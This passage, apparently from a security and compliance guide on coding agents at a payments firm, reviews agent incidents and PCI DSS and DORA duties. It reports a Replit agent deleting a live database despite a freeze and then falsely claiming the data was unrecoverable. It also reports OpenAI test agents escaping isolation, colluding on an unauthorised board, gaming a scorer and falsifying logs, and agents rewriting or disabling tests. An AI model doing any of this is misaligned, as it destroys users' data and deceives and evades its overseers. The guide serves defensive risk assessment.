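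OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications was available at the time, and its supply chain entry would have prompted a team to ask about hostile updates. OWASP's later announcement cites the incident under tool misuse instead. A reader starting from that heading might check which tools the agent has but never look at how it gets its updates. Under the registry's rules, the tampered release fits the supply chain code, and the attacker's use of the token fits identity and privilege abuse.

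The obvious protections would not have helped much. Penhallow could pin the extension to an approved version and compare fingerprints, as it does to guard against Plugin4Shell, but here the approved version was malicious. Waiting a few days before installing each update would give others time to notice a problem, but it would also delay fixes that suppliers ship quietly, as AWS did with Kiro. A reasonable compromise is to install each update first on a test machine with no live credentials, though that would not catch malicious code that waits before acting.

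AWS would have needed a different entry in its own inventory, for a token in the build system that could change the code of the next release. Penhallow has the same kind of exposure in row 17. Attackers still target such tokens. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an attacker known as hackerbot-claw obtained the token used to publish LiteLLM, a widely used AI library.

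### The deleted Replit database

Replit is a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, had been building an app on it for nine days when the agent deleted the app's live database, which contained 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

According to SaaStr's own account of the causes, development and live use shared a single database, so the agent could reach real data whenever it was working on the app. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the platform could not enforce it. After the deletion, the agent falsely told Lemkin that nothing could restore the data.

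Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin then recovered the data manually. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". Replit separated development databases from live ones, improved its restore function and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

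No attacker was involved, so no ATLAS technique applied. But OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications already included excessive agency, which should lead a team to ask whether an agent has more access than it needs. SaaStr could have asked that question and still answered it wrongly, because it had assumed that the databases were separate. Adding a harmless record during development and checking whether it appeared in the live app would have shown that they were not.

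The inventory would also have needed an entry for the freeze, noting that it was only an instruction, like AGENTS.md in Penhallow's row 4. Another entry would have covered how to restore the data without asking the agent, using a method the team had already tested.

Published sources classify the SaaStr incident differently. OWASP cites it as an example of a rogue agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* has a machine-assigned label from another scheme, "lack of capability or robustness", and lists the cause as unintentional. The first label might lead a team to watch its agent for deception, and the second to choose a better model. Neither label covers the shared database, which was the part that SaaStr or Replit could have fixed beforehand.

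A similar accident happened nine months later, after OWASP had published its agentic list. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) summarises press reports about a rental software company. A coding agent working in Cursor misread a routine task and deleted the live database and every backup, causing a 30-hour outage. Penhallow should therefore check whether its agent's credentials also give access to the backups. If they do, "we can restore it" is not a valid answer in row 11.

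### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. No attacker had given them instructions, and no employee had asked them to do it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had reduced their safeguards for the test. An internal research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, did most of the damage.

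OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around their isolation, reached the internet and obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI also invited outside investigators, Wijk and Cotra of METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI systems) and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart were exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

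The explanation for the agents' behaviour changed over the following weeks. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that could not be solved and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. A company that added this event to its threat model in July would have had to revise the entry in August.

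The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand very long transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but the investigators say this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

OpenAI would have needed several entries in its inventory to anticipate this. The first is any service that supposedly separate agents share, since it can connect them. At Penhallow, this could be an internal store of software packages that every developer's container uses.

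The second is what an agent does when it can't finish a task. OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A Penhallow developer can create a small version of this problem by asking the agent to make a test pass when the test is wrong. The agent might then change or disable the test. AGENTS.md should state that the agent may stop and report failure, and the reviewer should look closely at any change to a test.

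The third is the agents' own record. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, always on a small scale. Penhallow's row 19 lists tampering with the session log only as something an attacker might cause, so the team should also list it in the column for failures with no attacker.

The last item is the person who receives the warning. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed messages between agents and unexpected internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were. Penhallow's inventory lists its logs but not who reads them or whom that person should tell.

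Unlike the other two incidents, this one happened after OWASP released its agentic list, so it is a fairer test of the list. The "Rogue agents" entry describes the incident well, and a team that took it seriously would have asked what its agents might do outside their tasks. But the entry would not have led the team to the shared service.

The entry on communication between agents would probably not have helped either. The registry's version covers messages that someone forges, intercepts or alters in transit. OpenAI had not given many of these agents any way to communicate, so a team could reasonably have marked that entry "not applicable".

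Hugging Face, by contrast, could treat the agents as it would any outside attacker, and ATLAS suits that purpose whether or not a person directs the attack.

Penhallow has no reason to run such tests with safeguards off, so the incident is a poor guide to how likely its own agent is to commit a break-in. The incident does show that an agent can seriously harm another company without an attacker's help, and Penhallow's inventory has no row for harm to outsiders.

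### What incident records cannot show

To work out how often agents fail, a team needs to know how often people use them. If ten companies each report one deleted database, the rate is one in a thousand if they ran 10,000 agent sessions between them, but one in a million if they ran ten million. Nobody has the total number of sessions for agents in general, and Kumar and colleagues explicitly rule out using the registry to estimate rates or compare suppliers.

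The records also give little evidence of which protections work. News outlets seldom report attacks that a control stopped. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources give no information on how the controls performed, and the registry lists the agent's access to tools as unknown for all 487. Penhallow can learn from a record that an agent deleted a database, but often not which permissions allowed it to.

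Many events never become public. For example, a company may blame a developer for an agent's mistake. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study that drew on the views of 23 experts, notes that there is no standard for reporting security incidents involving AI agents. Each organisation therefore decides what to record. Kumar and colleagues also searched only in English.

Inclusion rules also affect which threats a list shows. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 events in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. The Amazon Q attack would not qualify, because the assistant never acted. Someone who read only this list would find no examples of compromised suppliers.

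Failures at regulated companies may be especially hard to find. If Penhallow's agent sent a batch of false refunds, the company might tell its regulator, its bank and the affected customers, and keep the details from everyone else. Lawyers might also advise staff not to discuss the cause. Where the law requires publication, an industry can instead look worse than others because it has to disclose more. The number of banks in a public registry is therefore weak evidence about how safely banks use agents.

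Penhallow can fill some of these gaps by recording its own incidents and near misses. Each entry should include the agent's tools and credentials at the time, any control that stopped the agent, and the evidence for the cause. The team should also count all agent sessions so that it can calculate rates. If the harness blocks five attempts to edit its settings in 20,000 sessions, for example, the rate is one per 4,000 sessions. If a month passes with no entries, somebody should check that the log is still working.

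## What the rules require a regulated team to show

Some of the records Penhallow would want for its own use are also compulsory. Penhallow handles card data, so its contracts with banks and card brands require it to follow PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. It also holds an EU licence as a payment institution, so it must comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554. DORA has applied to banks, payment firms and most other financial companies since January 2025.

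Neither regime has a chapter on coding agents. Both regulate changes, accounts, logs and suppliers, whatever tools a developer uses.

### PCI DSS: who reviews a change and who releases it

The current version of PCI DSS is 4.0.1 (PCI Security Standards Council, *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, 2024). A revision may follow, because the Council invited comments on this version between 3 June and 20 July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*.

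An agent that never sees a card number can still fall within the standard. Code repositories are in scope if their contents can affect the security of card data, and the refund service's repository can.

Under requirement 6.2.3, Penhallow must review its own software for vulnerabilities before releasing it. The review may be manual, automated or both. If it is manual, requirement 6.2.3.1 also requires that the reviewer be someone other than the original author and that management review and approve the change before release. "Management" can be anyone formally accountable for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer. A manual review therefore takes three people, but Penhallow's single approval before deployment (row 18) involves only two.

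Those two conditions don't apply to a purely automated review. Penhallow could have a second model review the agent's code, and an assessor might accept that under 6.2.3. But requirement 6.5.1 separately calls for authorised parties to approve every production change, and for that approval to be documented. The PCI Security Standards Council's non-binding *AI Principles* adv
ise against letting AI give management-level approval, because an AI system cannot accept responsibility, but they allow AI to supply input to a person's decision. On that reading, an approval from Copilot's reviewer could serve as the automated review but not as the approval to release, and Penhallow should set up its repository so that the reviewer's approval never counts as release approval.

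Requirement 6.5.1 also lists what has to accompany a change:

- a description and a reason
- the security impact
- the approval
- test results
- a way back to a secure state if the change fails

Assessors check this by picking recent changes and tracing each one to its paperwork. Penhallow can rehearse by choosing a change from last month and timing how long it takes to find all five items. The agent can draft the statement of security impact, but the statement has no value until a person has read it.

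The Council's guidance on 6.2.3.1 describes code review as tiring and most effective in small amounts. An agent can write more code in an hour than a colleague can read carefully in a day, so limiting the size of pull requests would improve review more than requiring another approval.

### PCI DSS: production, accounts and logs

Under Requirement 6.5.3, development must be separate from production, and access controls must enforce the separation. The forgotten cloud key (row 10) breaks that separation because the agent's container is a development environment and the key gives access to a live payment service. Penhallow does not comply with the standard today, even if the agent never uses the key.

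Live card numbers may not appear in development environments either, unless Penhallow protects those environments to the same standard as its card systems (6.5.5). A developer could break this rule by copying a production log into the container to help the agent find a bug. The Council suggests that reviewers check new code for logging that would capture sensitive data. This would keep card numbers out of the logs.

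The rules on accounts depend on whose account the agent uses. If Penhallow gives the agent a system account, requirement 7.2.5 limits that account to the least privilege it needs, and 7.2.5.1 requires periodic reviews of its access. Requirement 8.6.1 covers people who log in to system accounts and requires every action they take there to be attributable to an individual. A developer who steers an agent isn't quite logging in to its account, but the agent's actions can be just as hard to trace to a person. Penhallow would be wise to link each agent session to a named person anyway.

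Penhallow's agent currently works through the developer's own login (row 8). Every action can therefore be traced to an individual, but the record doesn't show whether the developer or the agent took it. The Council's AI principles recommend giving AI systems their own credentials, which a company can track and revoke.

Under Requirement 10, logs must record who did what, when, and to which data or system (10.2.2). Penhallow must protect them from alteration (10.3.2), copy them promptly to a central server or another place where they are hard to change (10.3.3), and keep them for twelve months, with the latest three months ready for analysis (10.5.1). A session log on a developer's laptop fails 10.3.2 and 10.3.3 if Penhallow relies on it as an audit log.

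None of these requirements mentions prompts. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends but does not require logging enough, where possible, to audit the prompts and reasoning behind an AI system's output. An assessor could therefore fail Penhallow for a log with no user identity, but would have trouble failing it for a missing transcript. The ticket can supply the reason for a change, but a transcript helps more if the developer later denies requesting the change.

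Any card numbers in the transcripts Penhallow keeps must be unreadable (3.5.1), and it may not keep card security codes at all once a payment is authorised (3.3.1). It should remove both before the harness writes the log, because deleting them later would mean changing a record that is supposed to stay unaltered.

The AI principles also include an instruction to treat the AI system as a potential "malicious insider" in threat analysis and incident rehearsals. Few teams would think to include their own coding tool in a fraud exercise, but Penhallow could do so with the hostile ticket.

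### DORA: every change, including a change of settings

The detailed rules under DORA are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), usually called the technical standards. Article 17 covers all changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems or security parameters. On any ordinary reading, moving a coding agent from manual approval to auto mode, or adding a hook to the project settings (row 5), changes a security parameter. Either change therefore needs a stated purpose, a check against security requirements and an independent approval, just as new refund code does.

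That goes well beyond how most developers treat these files. Penhallow could keep the burden small by fixing the important settings centrally and putting only those through change control. It also needs a procedure for changes a supplier makes. After Anthropic's switch to auto mode, for example, a company that relied on the default had a new security parameter that nobody had approved, but a company had nothing to document if its managed settings already fixed the mode.

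Article 17(1)(b) requires the functions that approve changes to be independent of the functions that request and implement them. Emergency changes can go through faster, but someone has to assess and approve them again afterwards, including any fix a developer lets the agent make during a live outage.

Several other articles fit rows in the inventory closely:

| Article of the technical standards | What it requires | Where it applies at Penhallow |
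|---|---|---|
| 8(2) | Separate production from development, including accounts, data and connections | The cloud key (row 10) |
| 12(2) | Log changes and system activity, protect the logs from tampering and detect when logging fails | Session log and change history (rows 19 and 20) |
| 16(1)(c) | Reduce the risk of both unintentional alteration and deliberate manipulation during development | Deleted files and unrequested edits (rows 11 and 13) |
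| 16(5) | Store only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised production data outside production | Logs that the agent reads (row 3) |
| 16(8) | Analyse and test open-source code, where feasible, before it goes into production | Packages the agent installs (row 22) |
| 21(c) | Keep users identifiable for their actions at all times | The developer's login (row 8) |

Article 16(1)(c) covers accidents and attacks together, unlike ATLAS and Cisco's framework. Article 16(9) extends the development rules, in proportion to risk, to systems built by people outside the technology department. If a support clerk at Penhallow uses a coding agent to make a small tool for sorting refund complaints, that tool needs testing and approval too.

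Unlike PCI DSS, the technical standards set no fixed period for keeping logs. Penhallow chooses one based on its risk assessment and the purpose of the log. Twelve months would satisfy the card rules, but keeping logs longer is worth the small storage cost because a dispute about a change can arise later and may be impossible to settle without them.

### DORA: the agent's suppliers

Under Article 28(1)(a) of DORA, a financial company remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it uses an outside technology supplier. A hosted coding agent is an ongoing digital service, so it falls within DORA's definition of an ICT service. Penhallow has to enter the contract in its register of suppliers (Article 28(3)) and make sure the contract covers the points in Article 30(2). These include where the supplier processes data, how it protects that data, what help it gives during an incident,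 and how Penhallow can end the agreement.

A developer who signs up with a company card and accepts the standard online terms may get none of this. Even an approved product can send prompts to a supplier that is not in the register, because some harnesses let the user pick from a menu of several companies' models. Penhallow should therefore record the harness supplier, the model supplier and the host separately in row 21, and restrict the menu to the combinations it has approved.

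When a service supports a "critical or important function", Article 30(3) adds stricter terms, including rights of access, inspection and audit, and an exit plan. Whether a coding agent supports such a function is a matter of judgement. If the agent stopped working, refunds would continue and developers would write code by hand, which suggests that it does not. But DORA's definition also covers defective performance, and a faulty change to the refund service could disrupt payments. A company whose agent only proposes code for people to review has a better case for avoiding the stricter terms than one whose agent can deploy. Penhallow should write down its reasoning either way, since a supervisor may ask for it.

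### Who is the author of an agent's change?

Suppose a developer asks for the refund fix, the agent writes it under the developer's account, and the same developer reads and approves it. Someone other than the author has reviewed the code only if the agent counts as the author. Otherwise, the developer has approved their own code.

Requirement 6.2.3.1 of PCI DSS refers to reviewers "other than the originating code author" but does not define the author of code that a program writes. A team could reasonably argue that the agent is the author, so the developer can review the code. The developer didn't write the lines, may never have seen them before, and can read them with fairly fresh eyes. This review might catch mistakes, which is one purpose of the rule.

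The argument fails for the other purpose, preventing fraud. The PCI Security Standards Council explains in its guidance on requirement 6.5.4 that separating roles means two people would have to collude to hide something. If the agent counts as the author, a dishonest developer needs no accomplice. They can ask the agent to raise a refund limit, approve the change and point to a review by someone other than the author. The review is also less likely to catch honest mistakes, because a developer who misunderstood the ticket will probably accept code based on the same misunderstanding.

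The Council's AI principles call for a single human to be responsible for what an AI system does. If the developer is that person, they can't also be the independent check on it.

DORA's technical standards don't mention authors, which avoids the question of who wrote the code. Article 17(1)(b) instead requires approval of a change to be separate from requesting and implementing it. A developer who requests a change therefore cannot approve it, even if an AI agent wrote the code.

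That wording requires independent "functions", and a colleague in the same team arguably belongs to the same function. The European Commission allows for differences in size and complexity between companies, so a small firm may be able to defend a colleague's approval. Penhallow would be safer having a release manager from outside the refund team approve changes that can move money. That manager could also fill the third role under PCI DSS.

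A workable rule is that whoever asks for a change is its author, and the record must name the agent as a tool. The rule also covers less obvious cases.

| Case | Who counts as the author | Who can approve |
|---|---|---|
| The agent commits under the developer's login | The developer | Somebody else |
| The agent opens the pull request from its own account | The developer who asked for it | Somebody else, though the repository may not enforce this |
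| A reviewer tells the agent to rewrite part of the change | The developer and the reviewer | A third person |
| The agent starts work automatically when a ticket arrives | The named owner of the automation | Anyone except that owner |
| A second agent reviews the first agent's code | The person who asked for the change | A person who did not ask for it |

A careful company can create the second case by giving the agent its own account, which makes the records clearer but means the repository shows the agent as the author. The developer who wrote the prompt then looks like an independent reviewer, so an ordinary rule against approving one's own pull request won't stop them from approving the change. GitHub closes this gap for its own Copilot agent. With any other agent, Penhallow has to test whether its repository refuses the requester's approval and, if it doesn't, add a check that compares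 the requester with the approver.

In the fourth case, it would be absurd to treat the customer as the author just because their email started the process. The owner of the automation chose to let tickets trigger changes and can turn the automation off.

These arrangements show that a second person had the chance to object, but not that the person read the change. Penhallow can collect some evidence of that, such as the time between opening and approving a pull request. An approval of 2,000 lines after 40 seconds would be a reason to talk to the reviewer.

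### Hospitals, listed companies and software makers

Other regulated organisations face similar duties in different legal forms.

The HIPAA Security Rule applies to American healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors when they handle electronic health information. It requires a risk analysis (45 CFR 164.308(a)(1)), a unique identity for each user (164.312(a)) and a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold health data (164.312(b)). A supplier that receives such data on a hospital's behalf generally has to sign a business associate agreement first. A hospital developer who pastes a patient's record into an agent whose supplier has not signed one may have caused a breach. The US health department proposed a stricter rule in January 2025, so a hospital should check which text applies before citing paragraph numbers to an auditor.

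Sarbanes-Oxley applies to companies with securities registered in the United States. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting. The act has no rule about code review, but companies usually include controls over software changes because a faulty program can produce false accounts. The company writes the control, and the auditor tests whether people follow it. If the control says that someone other than the developer must approve each change, a single approval by the wrong person is an exception, even if the code is perfect. A company that brings in coding agents should therefore reread its control descriptions, because statements such as "the developer writes and tests the code" may no longer be true.

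Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most of the Act's other duties start in December 2027.

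Penhallow may be a manufacturer under the Act if it sells online shops a plug-in that they install themselves, but its internal refund service is not a product on the market. A vulnerability that the agent wrote into the plug-in would count like any other. Penhallow would have 24 hours to respond and would need to know quickly which releases contain the faulty code, so the link between change and deployment (row 20) has to cover software that leaves the company. The Act can also help Penhallow as a customer, because coding-agent makers that sell installable software in the EU have the same reporting duties. However, their reports go to the authorities and may not reach a vulnerability scanner for some time.

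### Why the AI Act seldom reaches an internal coding agent

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes two of these duties that would matter to an agent's owner. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, and Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, with more oversight for more autonomous systems.

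A system is high-risk if its intended use is as a safety component of certain regulated products or for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as judging job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness. Fixing refund code is not on the list, however much authority the agent has. The Act therefore does not require logging for Penhallow's agent, although a mistake by that agent could do more harm than a mistake by a small system that sorts CVs.

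The exemption can stop applying if the use changes. Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so Penhallow should be careful about feeding agent session logs to an AI that ranks its developers. If a bank uses an ordinary coding agent to build a credit-scoring system, the scoring system is high-risk, but the agent remains a development tool. The bank has to show how it designed and tested the scoring system, including the parts the agent wrote.

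The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act moved the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and postponed those for systems in regulated products to August 2028. A compliance plan from early 2026 will probably have the wrong dates. The deadlines for DORA and PCI DSS did not change, so the AI Act delay is no reason for a company covered by either to relax its logging.

### Where official guidance is missing

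American banks have long based their oversight of models on guidance from their regulators. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, dates from 17 April. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls under its own risk management. The guidance is not enforceable, but regulators can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies planned to follow the guidance with a request for information on AI, including agents.

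A partial answer came in November, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) published a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), announcing a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The framework itself (OCC, 2026) has sixteen components, including human oversight, suppliers, testing, and documentation and auditability. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

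By that test, Penhallow's coding agent is the riskier kind as long as it can reach the cloud key. Removing the key would move it most of the way to the less risky kind.

Banks can use the OCC's framework to predict an examiner's questions, but it sets no supervisory expectations for them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The OCC discloses that it prepared its framework with AI assistance and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. A team could reasonably describe an agent's part in a change the same way, although one unnamed human would not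 satisfy PCI DSS.

Government contractors are waiting for more technical guidance from NIST. Many of them base their security on the controls in its Special Publication 800-53, and NIST plans overlays, which are selections of those controls adapted to particular kinds of AI system. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project took its present name, COSIS, on 20 October 2026. In early December, the project's page still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents only as proposed use cases. The only draft on the page was an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January.

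A contractor can't wait for the overlays, because the ordinary controls on access, change and audit already apply to whatever the agent touches. NIST has not yet given official guidance on how to apply them to agents, such as whether an agent needs its own identity. Until it does, the contractor should record its interpretation and the date, so that an assessor who disagrees can at least see that the choice was deliberate.

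### Breaches that need no attacker

Comparing these duties with the inventory gives a list of failures in which everyone acts in good faith and the agent does roughly what someone asked. The rules in the table are those that bind Penhallow, and "TS" marks an article of DORA's technical standards.

| Breach | How it happens on an ordinary day | Rules | A check that would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
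| An unattributable change (rows 8 and 20) | Several developers' agents push code through one shared account | PCI DSS 8.6.1; TS 21(c) | Pick a line of live code and name the person who asked for it |
| Self-approval (row 18) | The agent opens a pull request from its own account, and the developer who prompted it approves | PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 and 6.5.4; TS 17(1)(b) | Compare requester and approver for every merged change |
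| An unusable log (row 19) | The log exists, but nobody can match it to a change or prove that it is unaltered | PCI DSS 10.3 and 10.5.1; TS 12(2) | Reconstruct a six-month-old change from the records alone |
| Regulated data sent to an unapproved supplier (rows 14 and 21) | A developer tries a new agent with a personal account, and it reads a log with card numbers | PCI DSS 12.8; DORA 28 and 30 | Compare network destinations with the supplier register |
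| Access without a reason (row 10) | A key stays in the container after a test | PCI DSS 7.2.5; TS 21(a) | Ask an owner to justify each credential the agent can read |
| Live data in development (row 3) | A developer copies a production log to help the agent | PCI DSS 6.5.5; TS 16(5) | Search containers for valid card numbers |
| A setting changed without approval (row 5) | A developer loosens a permission rule to stop the prompts | TS 17(1) | Compare today's settings with the last approved version |

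Some of these rules apply only in certain cases. Requirement 8.6.1, for example, applies when people can log in to the shared account, and requirement 12.8 applies when a supplier handles card data or could affect its security. Penhallow's assessor may cite a different paragraph for the same fault.

There is some evidence that such failures matter in practice. Guda and colleagues built agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. Access reviews found service accounts with permissions that no job role justified, and the logs contained tool calls that nobody could trace to customer cases. The company's internal audit, rather than a simulated attack, exposed the most consequential problems. This is one deployment, described by the people who built it, and its agents did not write software. But both faults came from giving agents accounts and logs designed for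 something else, and a company could easily do the same with a coding agent.

An outside audit may miss these breaches because assessors check only a sample of changes. Suppose Penhallow deploys 1,000 changes in a year and developers approved their own agents' work in 20 of them. An assessor who examines 25 changes at random has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.98^25). Penhallow has the data on all 1,000 and can compare requester with approver in a single query, if it recorded who requested each change.

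## Reports from regulated deployments

Of the two fullest published accounts of agents under audit, one covers identity checks on credit applicants and the other covers operations at a healthcare company; neither covers coding. Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) covers coding agents, but at a start-up still preparing for its audit. All three accounts describe systems their authors built or ran, each at one site and with no comparison group. Penhallow can learn from them which faults occur in real use, but not how common those faults are.

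### An identity-checking system for consumer credit

Guda and colleagues built an identity-checking system in which one agent coordinates the others through four steps: verifying documents, fetching credit bureau data, checking the rules on bank payments and deciding whether the applicant needs extra verification. The coordinating agent then recommends passing the applicant, rejecting them or referring them to a person.

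Under the previous mix of manual work and fixed rules, a typical case took two to three days. With the agents, about four in five cases finished the same day. People handled the rest within a week, so some applicants in that group may have waited longer than before.

Guda and colleagues take six threat categories from security research and ask what financial regulation adds to each.

| Threat category | What regulation adds |
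|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A lender must give accurate reasons for refusing credit, so hostile text that changes the outcome can also make the stated reasons false |
| Identity and authorisation | Access reviewers expect a reason for every account's permissions, and a refusal must come from an identifiable decision process |
| Action auditability | A missing record can be a breach even if nobody attacked the system |
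| Tool abuse | The company has to show that the agent could not have exceeded its mandate |
| Data residency | Sending personal data to a model in another country may break the rules on transfers |
| Policy enforcement at the boundary | Supervisors expect a point where the company can inspect and stop an action |

The tool abuse row applies directly to Penhallow. Penhallow's log might prove that the agent never used the forgotten cloud key (row 10), but an auditor could still object that the agent could have used it.

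The categories come from research on attacks, but none of the three failures that Guda and colleagues report involved an attacker. One failure, which has little bearing on coding, was that login checks required both a phone number and an email address, so about one in nine applicants could not use the system because they had only one of them. The team rejected an alternative route on security and cost grounds. The other two failures, an outdated policy and tool logs that nobody could match to a case, have close counterparts in coding.

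### Five conditions and a proof

Guda and colleagues reduce the legal duties to five conditions that every case must meet. The last column translates them for Penhallow.

| Condition | In plain terms | For a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| C1, case-bound continuity | Every step carries the same case number | Every command, commit and deployment carries the ticket number |
| C2, least-privilege tool access | The agent can use only the tools its role and workflow allow | An agent fixing a refund bug cannot send refunds |
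| C3, current-policy grounding | The agent applies the policy now in force | The agent works from current instructions |
| C4, redaction before the model | No raw documents or personal data reach the model | The harness removes card numbers before it sends a prompt |
| C5, reconstruction | The case number is enough to recover the whole basis of the decision | The ticket number leads to what the agent read, ran and changed, and who approved it |

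C4 is the hardest to copy. The finance system extracted a few fields from each document, replaced personal details with tokens and sent the model only the result. A coding agent needs the source files, the error log and often the ticket to fix a bug, so a few fields aren't enough. Penhallow can remove card numbers from this material, but any hostile instruction in the remaining text will still reach the model.

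Guda and colleagues describe a procedure for testing the conditions. It takes a case number, reads the log, and checks for gaps in the event numbering, then for records of the policy, the redaction, the tool calls and the decision. They prove that it returns "complete" exactly when all five conditions hold. Cases with any other result go to a person.

The proof is short because the procedure checks the same conditions that define compliance. It is most useful for the assumptions it spells out:

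- Every tool call and every request to the model goes through a controlled gateway.
- The log contains every field that the conditions refer to.
- The lists of permissions and approved policies are correct, and the redaction works.
- The redaction software runs in a permitted location.
- Nobody can alter or delete log entries.

A coding agent with a shell can easily break the first assumption. It can write a script that calls a service directly, and the log may record only that the script ran.

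Even when every assumption holds, "complete" means only that someone can reconstruct the decision, and the decision may still be wrong. The procedure also misses cases where an agent uses a permitted tool for a bad purpose, or where hostile text leads to an outcome the policy allows. At Penhallow, a harmful increase in the refund limit could have a ticket, a transcript, passing tests and an approval.

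### Instructions that had gone out of date

The lender's compliance team dropped the extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score. An automatic feed delivered the new policy, but a person had to approve it before the agents could use it. In the meantime, the agents kept applying the old policy and put applicants through checks the company no longer required. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had not detected.

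Guda and colleagues contradict themselves about the approval step, describing it in one place as the remedy introduced after this failure and in another as the root cause. If the step was the cause, a control meant to block bad instructions also prevented a correction from getting through.

Their checking procedure might have missed the failure too. It tests whether a policy is approved and within its dates, and the old version would pass if nobody had changed its end date. They suggest sending affected cases to a person as soon as a newer policy is waiting for approval.

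In a coding project, the closest equivalent is an outdated AGENTS.md. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of the choices.

Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

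Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code where it conflicts with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped.

Penhallow should be careful with that sentence, because AGENTS.md was what had fallen out of date in every one of these projects. If the security team has just added a stricter rule to the file, the code is out of date instead, and the agent might copy the insecure routine that the rule was meant to replace, as the agents tested by Sun and colleagues often did. Penhallow could exempt security rules from the sentence and keep the request to report conflicts.

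The experiment mostly tested matters of style on small, artificial projects, so it doesn't show how often a stale file causes a compliance failure. But stale files are probably common. Xu and Wu cite research that found 73.8% of AI configuration files in 441 company repositories had never changed after their first commit. Penhallow should give AGENTS.md (row 4) an owner and a review date, as it would any other policy.

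### Actions that nobody could tie to a decision

Nobody could trace the finance system's tool calls to customers because the log entries had no case number. The team made the number compulsory on every call, which meant changing and retesting every tool. Internal audit could then follow any case from its number. Penhallow can avoid most of that work by requiring a ticket number whenever it builds or buys an MCP server.

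*Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a format for linking an agent's session logs to its output. For coding work, the format ties the sessions to a commit once the commit exists. But an agent could send a refund or delete a file in a session that produces no commit, so Penhallow should attach the ticket number to every session from the start.

Even with those links, the company may not know who made a decision. Manji is the technical lead at Bashi AI, a London company that makes credit-analysis software and was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. Bashi AI required someone other than the author to approve every change to the main branch. Manji compared GitHub's records of 786 pull requests merged from July to October 2026 with saved transcripts of Claude Code sessions.

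From 3 October, when the rule was fully in force, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding automatic dependency updates, had a valid approval. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's own account. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production.

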